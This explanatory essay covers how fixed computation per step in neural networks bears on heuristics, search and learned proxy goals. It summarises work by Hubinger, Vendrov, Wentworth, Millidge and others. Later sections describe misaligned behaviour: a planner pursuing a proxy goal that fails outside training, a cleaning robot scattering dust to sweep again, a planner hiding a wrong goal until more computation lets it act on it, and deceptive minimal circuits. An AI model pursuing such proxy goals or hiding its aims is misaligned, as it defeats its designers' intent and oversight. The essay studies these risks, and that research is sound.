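# Limited computation per step in neural networks: heuristics, planning and learned goals

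## What a fixed amount of computation per step means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network does roughly the same amount of computation each time it produces an output, such as the next word of a text or a move in a game. The network's design determines that amount, and the difficulty of the case has almost no effect on it.

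Researchers in AI safety suspect that this limit has two consequences. One is that a network with little computation for each decision will rely on rules of thumb, because it has too little to work out where each choice leads. The other is that it will pursue a stand-in for the goal its designers rewarded, if the stand-in takes less computation to pursue. How a network decides and what its decisions aim at can vary separately, so evidence for one consequence is mostly not evidence for the other, though people often treat it as if it were.

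### One forward pass

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so the layers have to run in order. Positions within a layer don't depend on one another's results, so the hardware computes thousands of them in parallel. After the last layer, the model turns the result at the last position into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. This run from input to output is called a forward pass, and in a language model it yields one token.

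The cost of a pass is easy to estimate. Each weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with N weights needs about 2N operations per token; *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a language model for code, derives the figure this way. Attention adds an amount that grows with the length of the text. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) puts the total per token at

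2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (tokens of context) × (attention width)

and treats the second term as minor while the context is shorter than about twelve times the model's width, meaning the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. For a width of 4,096 that covers texts of up to about 49,000 tokens. A model with 8 billion weights therefore spends some 16 billion operations on the next token whether the text so far is "the capital of France is" or a request for the product of two six-digit numbers. A longer text costs more, but a harder question of the same length doesn't.

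### Total operations and serial depth

Sixteen billion operations may not be enough to solve even a problem that can be stated in one sentence, because most of the operations happen at the same time. For many problems the limiting factor is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In a set of easy puzzles, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so a hundred helpers finish far sooner than one. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others, so the extra helpers have nothing to do. The total work may be the same in both cases.

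The same gap between total operations and serial steps appears even in a tiny network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The first hidden layer takes only two steps because, with one input, there is nothing to add. The second takes four: one to multiply, two to add four numbers in pairs, and one to replace negative totals with zero. The output takes three. The serial depth, or number of steps that must happen one after another, is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Counting by the same rules gives 47 operations in total. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units raises the number of operations to 159 but the depth only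 to 11.

Transformers scale in much the same way. A wider model does far more computation per pass, but its chain of sequential steps is hardly any longer. Doubling the length of the text adds only a step or two of addition per layer. A much longer chain requires more layers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that the depth of openly released models closely follows their layer count and has grown slowly.

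### Several passes for one answer

A language model can get round the limit by writing. Each token it produces joins the input to the next forward pass, so a result from the top layer in one pass can enter at the bottom layer in the next. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a form of working memory, and points out that in a transformer it is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. A model first tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Each line can build on the ones before it, and a thousand tokens of such text takes about a thousand forward passes in a row. The limit on each pass still applies,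 so any planning that goes into a single token has to happen in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to each other. Planning done this way, without written steps, is called latent planning.

Some newer models also lengthen the forward pass itself. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that Raschka describes, sends each token through its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer runs in sequence. Other looped designs vary the number of loops from token to token, which can help because some tokens take more loops to settle. In the looped model that *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines, the median token's internal state settled by the sixth loop, while about a tenth of tokens were still changing at the average depth used in training. An ordinary transformer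 runs both kinds of token through the same number of layers. Raschka thinks it highly likely that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops, which OpenAI has not explicitly confirmed. If it does, the loops must be few, since Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Heuristics, plans and search

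For example, an agent (a program that acts one move at a time) might be in a maze where its designers reward it for reaching the door, which is red. The door is due east of the junction where the agent stands, but the corridor that runs east ends at a wall. A longer route that starts north and bends round leads to the door.

Training might produce the rule "go toward the red door". This is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of the situation to an output without comparing possible futures. Here the features are the door's colour and direction, and the output is a move. The rule takes very little computation in a maze of any size, but at this junction an agent that follows it walks into the wall. Heuristics can also work well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where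 simple rules are enough for perfect play, so looking ahead would add nothing.

The agent might instead compare routes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. (Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.) In the maze, a plan might be north, north, east, south. The paper defines search as a decision process that generates several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A searching agent at the junction would trace the east corridor as far as the wall, trace the northern route as far as the door, and go north.

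A network can have a plan without searching for one. For example, an agent trained in a single maze could have the right sequence of turns stored in its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore test for a plan separately from search. To pass, a simple model must be able to predict the network's future actions from its internal state, and altering that state must change the actions to match. Their Sokoban network passed, but they found little sign that it compared alternative plans. The distinction between search and heuristics is also blurred because a search may use a heuristic to estimate how promising a half-finished route is.

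Search takes more computation than the heuristic, and the amount grows with the maze. Ten two-way junctions in a row make 1,024 routes. A wide network could examine many routes in parallel, but it would have to trace each one in sequence, corridor by corridor, unless it had some shortcut. The network learned the heuristic "toward the red door" during training, over thousands of earlier mazes, and now only has to apply it. This is precomputation, which some researchers call amortisation.

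### The goal the network serves

The red door example comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who imagine an agent that trains only in mazes where the doors happen to be red. The training objective, the score by which training selects the network, is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. A different objective would give 1 for reaching anything red. The two objectives always agree in the training mazes, so an agent that pursues red things gets the same reward as one that pursues doors.

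Now suppose the agent enters a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to a blue door, go to a red object, or fail to do anything sensible. A trained network's learned objective is the goal the network itself pursues, if it has one. A proxy objective is a learned objective that differs from the training objective but correlated with it during training, such as "reach something red". Much of the literature follows Hubinger and colleagues in calling the training objective the "base objective" and the learned one the "mesa-objective".

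A search needs a standard for ranking its options, and that standard is its learned objective in the strict sense. A bundle of heuristics may have no such standard. We can still ask what its behaviour seems meant to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, but they concede that even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense. When we call a heuristic's goal right or wrong, we are using "goal" in this looser sense, to mean the outcome the rule tends to produce.

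With that allowance, any method can go with any goal. Take a new maze with a blue door and a red barrel, each behind a wall that the agent has to get round:

| Method | Goal: reach a door | Goal: reach something red |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Heads straight for the blue door and gets stuck at the wall | Heads straight for the barrel and gets stuck at the wall |
| Search | Finds the way round to the blue door | Finds the way round to the barrel |

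Safety researchers worry most about the searching agent that ends up at the barrel, because its competence carries over to the new maze but its goal does not. The agent that runs into a wall on its way to the right door fails in a much more ordinary way.

The two questions call for different experiments. To learn about the method, an experimenter would keep the door red and move the walls. Success would only suggest that the network searches, because a good enough heuristic can also handle many layouts, and whether a network searches depends on its internal workings. To learn about the goal, the experimenter would keep the walls in place and change the colours. If the agent then crosses an open room to reach the barrel, that shows it has a proxy objective but not whether it compares routes. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that limited computation favours both proxies and heuristics, but these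 hypotheses need separate evidence.

### Caps and prices

A limit on computation can be a cap or a penalty, and the difference affects what training selects. A cap sets a maximum but doesn't reward using less, while a penalty grows with the amount used. The number of layers in a transformer is a cap, because every layer runs on every token and a network gains nothing by leaving half of them idle. A cap therefore excludes a search that is too long to fit, but a shorter one can still compete with a heuristic on results. Under a penalty, the heuristic can win even against a search that fits easily, if its results are nearly as good. Whether ordinary training also imposes a hidden penalty on computation is contested.

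Penalties on computation are easiest to identify when designers add them deliberately. One example is a penalty on the length of the chain of thought, which Korbak and colleagues warn might lead a model to cut out important reasoning steps. The Sokoban network had both a fixed limit on computation per move and a penalty for each move. It had nine layers of computation in sequence for each move (three layers, each applied three times), and it lost 0.1 of reward every time it moved. Its internal state carried over from one move to the next, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes paced in circles before an irreversible push. The pacing reduced its reward but gave it more passes in which to improve its plan.

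## The argument that limited computation favours heuristics and proxy goals

The standard argument that limited computation favours heuristics and proxy goals comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They expected search to appear mainly in networks more advanced than those of 2019, so they argued from general considerations and did no experiments. One part of the argument is about whether a network searches at all, and the other is about what goal it will have if it does.

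### Work done in training and work done at runtime

Finding a good course of action means ruling out bad ones. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. A maze with ten two-way junctions has 1,024 routes, so finding the right one takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. Training can do this work in advance, or the network can do it at runtime (each time it runs) by comparing routes.

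Their model of the choice between the two is a single formula:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

- N is the number of different situations that the network has to handle. The model assumes that each one needs a completely different policy (a policy is a way of choosing actions).
- P is the total work that training does, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
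- x is the work that the network does itself, at runtime, on the situation in front of it.
- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to produce a network capable of x bits of runtime work.
- "Argmax" means the value of x that makes the bracket as large as possible, and x* is that value.

Training uses f(x) to give the network the ability to search, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning heuristics. Training has to spread that tuning over all N situations, so each gets only a share, but the network can apply all x bits to whichever situation it is in. The bracket adds the two contributions. The value of f(x) can't exceed P, the total available to training, and the network's limited computation at runtime also caps x.

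Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. As an illustration, take f(x) = x², which makes each extra bit of search harder to train than the last, and let P be 1,000. With 10 situations, the best x is 5. Training then uses 25 bits on the ability to search and 975 on heuristics, or 97.5 per situation. Adding the 5 bits from search gives a total of 102.5 per situation. Heuristics alone would have given 100, so search adds only 2.5 bits.

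With 100 situations, the same tuning has to cover ten times as many situations as before. The bracket would keep growing up to x = 50, but that would take 2,500 bits. The 1,000 bits available from training run out at x = √1,000, or about 31.6. All of them therefore go into search, which gives a total of 31.6 per situation, compared with 10 from heuristics alone.

If the network can do at most 8 bits of work at runtime, the result for 10 situations doesn't change. With 100 situations, the total drops from 31.6 to 17.4 bits, and 936 of the 1,000 bits from training go back into heuristics. Suppose that, instead of a cap, each bit of runtime work subtracts 0.9 from the total. The best amount of runtime work, x, for 100 situations is then 5 bits, even though the network could run a much longer search.

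| Situations | Limit on runtime work | Best x | Heuristics, per situation | Total, before any price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None, or a cap of 8 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 100 | None | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 100 | Cap of 8 | 8 | 9.4 | 17.4 |
| 100 | Price of 0.9 per bit | 5 | 9.75 | 14.75 |

In this model, search remains valuable, and the capped network still searches as much as the cap allows. The cap leads to heuristics because, once the network reaches that limit, developing heuristics is the best remaining way for training to improve performance.

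A network that searches by brute force must compare 2^x plans to do x bits of work. It would reach a cap of 8 bits by comparing 256 plans, while 31.6 bits would take roughly 3.3 billion. Each doubling of computation adds only one bit. A search that uses heuristics to skip unpromising plans can do much more work with the same computation.

The exact figures depend on f. If f(x) were 50x, the best network would do no search with 10 situations and 20 bits of search with 100. But for any f that doesn't depend on N, more situations never make the best x smaller, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

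The assumption that every situation needs its own policy is harder to defend. A rule like "go toward the door" is useful in many mazes because most mazes have something in common. If the 100 situations fall into ten groups and one rule serves each group, then N is effectively 10, and the best x falls from 31.6 back to 5. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, since an environment can keep the same broad features while its details vary at random. They also assume that training a network to search takes about the same amount of training however varied the environment is. But a searching network has to predict the results of its actions, which is harder in a more varied world, so variety can make search harder to learn as well as more useful.

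A textbook-style treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes a similar trade-off for someone running a model. Computation spent on training improves every later answer, while computation spent at runtime improves only one. Billions of queries therefore favour training, and a few very valuable ones favour runtime search. This argument depends on how often people use the model, whereas N is the number of different situations it encounters. A billion nearly identical questions favour precomputation on both measures, but if the questions have little in common, their variety favours runtime search while their number still favours precomputation.

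Developers in 2019 spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that most models of the time were probably networks of highly tuned heuristics, except in board games, where designers had to add search by hand.

### Proxy goals as precomputed work

A network that searches also has to spend computation on scoring its plans. Hubinger and colleagues start from this point in a passage they call "Proxy choice as pre-computation". A planner that pursues the training objective itself has to work out, on every run, how the things it can affect bear on that objective. This may take a lot of computation, and the result may be wrong. Training can instead do this work once, by identifying which intermediate outcomes tend to lead to reward and producing a network that pursues them directly. The network then has more computation left for making plans.

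Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy, though they say it doesn't hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about food, company, sex and avoiding pain, all of which were correlated with reproduction in the environment where humans evolved. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that an injured toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it had a reason to avoid stubbing its toe. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need that reasoning.

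In the maze with red doors, the network could learn a proxy because both goals earned identical rewards. The precomputation argument applies even when the goals earn different rewards in training and the proxy sometimes leads the network to choose the wrong plan. The proxy can still earn more reward overall if evaluating it takes so little computation that the network can consider many more plans. The argument requires that the true goal take a lot of computation to evaluate, which isn't the case in the maze, where recognising a door takes about as much computation as recognising a red object.

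Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure towards proxies to grow with the complexity of the environment, because there is more computation to save and more possible proxies. The relationship between the proxy and the training objective has to be fairly stable, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

### How good a proxy has to be

An imperfect proxy for the true goal can let a planner compare many more plans. Suppose a planner has 1,000 units of computation for each decision, and scoring a plan takes 100 units with the true goal but only 1 with the proxy. The planner can compare 10 plans by the true goal or 1,000 by the proxy.

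Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, analysed a problem of the same form, in which a hiring committee interviews n candidates and picks the one who seems best. The interviews are an imperfect guide to how good the candidates are. If both the candidates' quality and the interviewers' errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the result is simple:

expected gain = (expected gain from the best of n under perfect judgement) × (correlation between apparent and true quality)

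A correlation of 1 means that the two always agree, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The best of 10 random plans is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical plan. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that puts the figure for the best of 1,000 at 3.24. The planner with the proxy therefore does better if 3.24 times the proxy's correlation with the true goal is more than 1.54, which means a correlation above about 0.47. At a correlation of 0.8, the planner with the proxy gains 2.59 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for the planner with the right goal.

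The answer depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget (units) | Plans scored by the true goal | Plans scored by the proxy | Correlation above which the proxy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.74 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.83 |

With 100 units, a planner that uses the true goal can score only one plan and has no alternative to compare it with, so any proxy with a positive correlation does better. With larger budgets the proxy has to be more accurate, because each extra plan adds less to the expected best score. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives an expected best of 3.04 for 500 draws and 4.86 for a million, an increase of only 60 per cent for 2,000 times as many candidates. *Common Selection Scenarios*, a guide to such calculations, gives a compatible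 rule of thumb that the number of candidates usually matters more than the accuracy of the measurement, until the number is large or the accuracy is poor. On these assumptions, the pressure toward proxies is greatest when computation is most limited.

However, the calculation leaves out a planner that uses both standards. With 1,000 units, it could score 500 plans by the proxy and then score the best five by the true goal. At a correlation of 0.8, it would gain about 2.8, compared with 2.59 for the proxy alone and 1.54 for the true goal alone. So a proxy can save computation without being the network's goal. The network can use it as a heuristic to find plans worth checking, then choose among those plans by the true goal.

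This seems a serious objection to the precomputation argument, but the mixed planner has drawbacks too. It has to apply two scoring methods in sequence, which makes the chain of computation longer. It may also be harder for training to find, because each small change to the weights has to improve performance given what the rest of the network already does. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network has to model how its actions affect the proxies before it can benefit from modelling how the proxies affect the true goal. They therefore expect planners to start with proxy goals and possibly acquire the true goal later.

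### When the proxy stops working

Once training ends, nothing corrects the proxy. If the planner above, which has 1,000 plans to choose from, moves to an environment where the proxy's correlation with the true goal is 0.2 instead of 0.8, its expected gain falls from 2.59 to 0.65, well below the 1.54 that a planner with the true goal would get. At a correlation of zero, its choices are no better than random. At −0.5, its expected result is 1.62 standard deviations worse than a random plan, and with 100,000 plans to choose from it would be 2.2 worse. More computation then makes the results worse, because the planner becomes better at finding plans that score well on the proxy.

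For example, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. In training, this keeps the floors clean. If the robot later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again.

The correlation can also fail with no change in the environment, because the planner gets more computation. Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner with the wrong goal and two strategies for reaching it, one simple and one complicated. Only the simple one does what the designers want. While limited computation keeps the planner from finding the complicated strategy, the planner behaves well and its proxy goal stays hidden. It stops behaving well once it has run for long enough to find that strategy.

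The normal distribution hides this problem because it makes the proxy as informative about extreme plans as about ordinary ones, so searching harder always helps as long as the correlation is positive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a different result for reward functions that people specify in a limited number of bits. Unless the specification is astronomically detailed, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it brings about a catastrophe. But for any given amount of detail, some proxy does better than present-day performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem concerns goals that people specify and may not carry over to goals that a network learns. If it does, a tight limit on computation would make proxy goals more common but less harmful, and the harm would come when someone lifted the limit.

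### Fewer planners, but more proxies among them

These two parts of the argument have opposite implications for penalising computation. Search takes time at runtime, so a penalty on running time should shift more of the work into training and produce fewer planners. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never searches. But they call a time penalty a double-edged sword, because scoring plans by the true goal also takes time, so among the planners that do appear, the penalty favours those that score plans by a faster proxy.

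A penalty on computation can favour a proxy that would lose under a cap alone. A proxy whose correlation with the true goal is 0.4 falls short of the 0.47 it needs under a cap of 1,000 units, and the true goal wins by 1.54 standard deviations to 1.30. With a penalty of 0.001 standard deviations per unit of computation instead of the cap, scoring a plan by the true goal reduces the gain by 0.1. A planner using the true goal then does best to stop at six plans, for a net gain of 0.67, while a planner using the proxy can score 100 plans for a net gain of 0.90.

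Whether such a penalty makes AI systems safer depends on how much it reduces the number of planners and how much it raises the share of planners with proxy goals. Suppose that without the penalty, 50 out of 100 training runs produce planners, and 10 of those have proxy goals. With the penalty, only 20 runs produce planners. If 8 of those have proxy goals, the penalty has helped a little. If 16 do, it has made planners with proxy goals, which safety researchers worry about, more common even though there are fewer planners overall. These figures are invented, and the argument gives no reason to think either case is more realistic.

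### The case for search

Hubinger and colleagues also give several reasons to expect search even though it takes more computation. One is the variety of situations a network meets, which the formula expresses through N. A searching network can work out a response to a new situation immediately, while a network of heuristics needs more training. They compare this to the difference between plants and animals. Plants behave simply because evolution had to tune their behaviour directly, while animals have nervous systems that let them find good responses for themselves.

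A second reason training might produce search is compression. A list of every turn in a long, complicated maze takes a lot of space to write down, but a general method for solving mazes is short. If training is biased towards short programs, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it trained in only one. A bias towards fast programs would instead count against search. Hubinger and colleagues expect both biases to favour proxy goals, because there are many possible proxies and some will be simpler to state than the true goal.

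Memory also helps, because a network that can save intermediate results can spread a computation over several outputs. The pacing Sokoban network and language models that write out their reasoning both benefit from this. Networks that have to predict people may have another reason to search. People plan, so predicting them involves reasoning about planning, and a network could reuse the same mechanisms to make its own plans.

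Ivan Vendrov objects to the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). (Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting weights in training.) Vendrov argues that search looks attractive when only the length of the program counts. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order, but no one with limited computing time would choose it. Training a modern network is more like looking for the settings that give the best approximate answer in perhaps 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Any operation used to compare plans is then unavailable for a better set of heuristics. Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

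John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that people who think search takes too much computation usually have in mind a crude method that lists complete plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead deals with one constraint at a time, ruling out many plans at each step. If their calendar is full, they first look for a free hour, then pick a shop near wherever they will be, and then perhaps notice that the frozen food has to go straight home.

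Search of this kind relies on heuristics, and Wentworth argues that there are general ways to produce them. One is to ignore some of the constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest route is a straight line, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which corridors to try first in the real maze. Such heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a network can reuse them when its goal changes. A search procedure can also call itself with a different goal. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento. Wentworth concludes that training on varied problems should favour one compact search procedure that accepts many different goals.

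This changed Vendrov's mind considerably. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called the general production of heuristics a strong argument for expecting search, despite its overhead. But Vendrov thought the argument from search calling on itself applied only to networks with recurrence (networks that feed their results back through the same layers), which excluded the transformers of the time. Vendrov also still rejected the compression argument, arguing that ordinary training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs.

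Wentworth's argument weakens the formula's contrast between tuned heuristics and runtime search, because better heuristics also reduce the computation that search needs. Training effort that goes into heuristics therefore needn't detract from search. The argument doesn't settle whether the resulting search fits into one forward pass.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov considers a process more like search the more candidates it evaluates, so a person who considers a few dozen options is hardly searching. Wentworth counts anything that can take a problem from a broad class and return a plan. *Searching for Search* says that researchers don't really know what search is, or which algorithms to expect in a neural network. A network could meet Wentworth's definition and still fail a test that looks for rejected alternatives.

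### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge describes the choice as one between direct and amortised optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimisation means computing a good response to each new situation on the spot, for example by searching through a tree of possible moves. Amortised optimisation is a form of precomputation in which the system learns from many examples a function that maps situations directly to responses, so the computation used for learning is spread over all later uses. Most modern machine learning is amortised in this sense.

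Direct and amortised optimisers should behave differently as they get more computation. Given only the rules of chess and enough computing power, a direct optimiser can play arbitrarily well, and it can also start to behave in new ways. An amortised chess player would have to learn from millions of games. In unfamiliar positions, its play depends on how well the learned function generalises, so Millidge expects its behaviour to stay closer to what it has done in the past.

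Many systems combine amortised (learned) responses with search or planning. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use a trained network to suggest good moves and estimate how promising a position is, then use search to improve on the network's suggestions. People seem to do something similar, acting out of habit when a task is familiar and planning when it is new and important. Millidge's best guess, held with a lot of uncertainty, is that advanced AI will also be a mixture, mostly amortised.

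Amortised training could still produce a network that performs direct optimisation internally, if that were the best way to compute the answers. Millidge thinks a fixed-length pass makes this difficult, because powerful search needs many repeated steps and current networks support branching poorly. Larger networks or new designs could change that. Direct optimisation could also develop across several passes, through the text the model writes.

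Millidge's distinction matters for goals because the precomputation argument assumes that a planner has two separate parts. In the calculation with 1,000 plans, one part produces plans and the other scores them, so training can replace a scoring standard that needs a lot of computation with one that needs less, and leave the rest alone. Wentworth's search procedure would have this form, since it takes its goal as an input. An amortised network may not, because it repeats and generalises the kinds of behaviour that earned reward in training and may have no single standard that it applies to everything. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a network a coherent goal, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. If a network doesn't score plans at all, a proxy goal can't save computation by making scoring easier, and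 the network's failures in new situations may look more like bad habits than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

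## Whether training favours fast solutions or simple ones

The number of layers in a transformer only caps its computation per step, whereas the argument so far has treated computation as something a network has to economise on. In a transformer with 40 layers, a heuristic that finishes in layer 5 gets no more reward than a search that finishes in layer 20 and chooses the same move. Even *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an anonymous post in favour of penalising running time, concedes that networks in practice run for a fixed number of layers.

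Any pressure to use fewer weights must therefore come from other functions that need them. A language model has to recall facts, follow grammar and track who "she" refers to, all in one pass, and weights that compare plans can't also store facts. A method that needs fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which should raise the network's reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, finds this the most convincing reason to expect simplicity.

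A network has a limited number of layers, but two functions can run side by side through the same 40 layers if the network is wide enough. A slow function therefore delays only the functions that need its result. If turning a plan into words takes 15 layers, the plan must be ready by layer 25. Having it at layer 5 is no better than having it at layer 20, unless the network has a use for the layers in between.

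If competition for capacity is the only pressure, it should ease as networks grow. A planning method that lost out in a small network could survive in a large one, though it would be most at risk in a network that has to learn many unrelated things. A built-in penalty on computation would keep favouring heuristics even in a network with plenty of spare capacity. A third possibility is that training favours short descriptions, however long they take to run. Extra depth should then lead networks to learn compact procedures that take many steps, such as search.

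### Schmidhuber's speed prior

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data are seen. In Ray Solomonoff's version, from the 1960s, the hypotheses are computer programs, and a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that needs a trillion years counts as much as one of the same length that finishes at once. No computer can calculate this prior exactly.

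Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a computable alternative. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains that the idea came from physics. If a machine with limited resources generates everything we observe, then results that take a long time to compute should be rare. Schmidhuber required the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute to be at most about 1/t. The algorithm that defines the prior runs a randomly chosen program and tosses a coin whenever the program uses up its time allowance, doubling the allowance on heads and ending the run on tails.

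Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out how this prior trades time against length, and proposed a variant of their own. For a program of L bits that runs for t steps, the weights are, up to a constant factor:

- Solomonoff's prior: 2^(−L)
- the variant from Filan and colleagues: 2^(−L) / t
- Schmidhuber's speed prior: 2^(−2L) / t

Two programs could produce the same data but differ in length and running time. One is 100 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps (about a trillion), while the other is 120 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps (about a thousand).

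| Prior | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−100) | 2^(−120) | Short, by about a million to one |
| Filan and colleagues | 2^(−140) | 2^(−130) | Fast, by about a thousand to one |
| Schmidhuber | 2^(−240) | 2^(−250) | Short, by about a thousand to one |

So Schmidhuber's speed prior favours the slow program here. One extra bit of length lowers a program's weight as much as two doublings of running time, so the prior strongly favours simplicity as well as speed. But as the data get longer, programs whose running time grows faster than that of the fastest program lose all their influence.

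Writers on AI alignment use the term "speed prior" much more loosely. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, applies it to a class of preferences that includes favouring small circuits, shallow circuits, and programs with a low average or maximum running time. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, distinguishes two of these. A "max" speed prior favours the program with the lowest cap on its computation, and an "average-case" speed prior favours the program that uses the least computation on average. Under the max prior, a program can still waste whatever computation its cap allows, particularly on easy inputs, whereas the average-case prior penalises that waste.

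### Search inside the smallest circuit

Much of the alignment debate has been about circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A forward pass is similar, but uses arithmetic instead of logic. In 2018 Paul Christiano asked, in *Open question*, whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a planner with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals. Christiano suspected that it couldn't. If a daemon goes through complicated reasoning about whether to do the job well and always concludes "yes", a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and assume the answer is "yes".

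This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning might be scrambled like an encrypted message, so that no efficient procedure could find the part to cut. Christiano also thought the question had little direct practical importance, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong bias towards simplicity.

Hubinger answered with a conditional argument that a minimal circuit can be deceptive. The argument assumes that, for some large family of tasks, the smallest circuit works by searching for a policy and then running it. This is plausible for tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples", since people solve them by training a network. The search has to be quick, so it will find a policy that is easy to find, even if that policy is slow to run. The argument also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on one of these tasks. All the tasks can then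 be merged into a single task that starts by picking one of them at random. The same circuit is still the smallest that reaches the required average score, so the merged task has a deceptive minimal circuit.

The merging step doesn't use the definition of deception, so the argument works for any property that a search might find. The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise that the smallest circuit searches. This premise conflicts with the earlier conjecture by Hubinger and colleagues that the smallest circuit never searches.

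Critics of the premise ask why a fast program would search for a good policy when the policy could be written in from the start. In the extreme case, the fastest program is a lookup table, which lists the right output for every input and does no search. *Musings on the Speed Prior* accepts this for a strong enough penalty on depth or running time. A table for 100-bit inputs does well under a penalty on depth, because finding the right entry takes only about 100 yes-or-no choices in a row. But it needs about 10^30 entries, so it does very badly under a penalty on the number of gates, and no real network could hold it. The realistic alternative to search is a set of heuristics that share parts, and whether that set is smaller than a search depends mostly on how varied the situations are.

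Hubinger also doubts that a preference for speed would produce networks that work well outside training. For example, a program might predict how balls bounce around in a box, where each ball has so far hit only its near neighbours. The shortest such program checks every pair of balls for collisions. A faster one checks only neighbours, so it goes wrong once the balls mix.

Hubinger's other evidence is double descent, in which performance on new data improves with model size, worsens around the size at which models can just fit the training data, then improves again. If size approximates running time, the fastest model that fits the training data will be one of the worst on new data. Hubinger responds that depth may be a better measure of running time. Networks with very different ratios of depth to width perform about equally well, so penalising depth might do little harm to performance.

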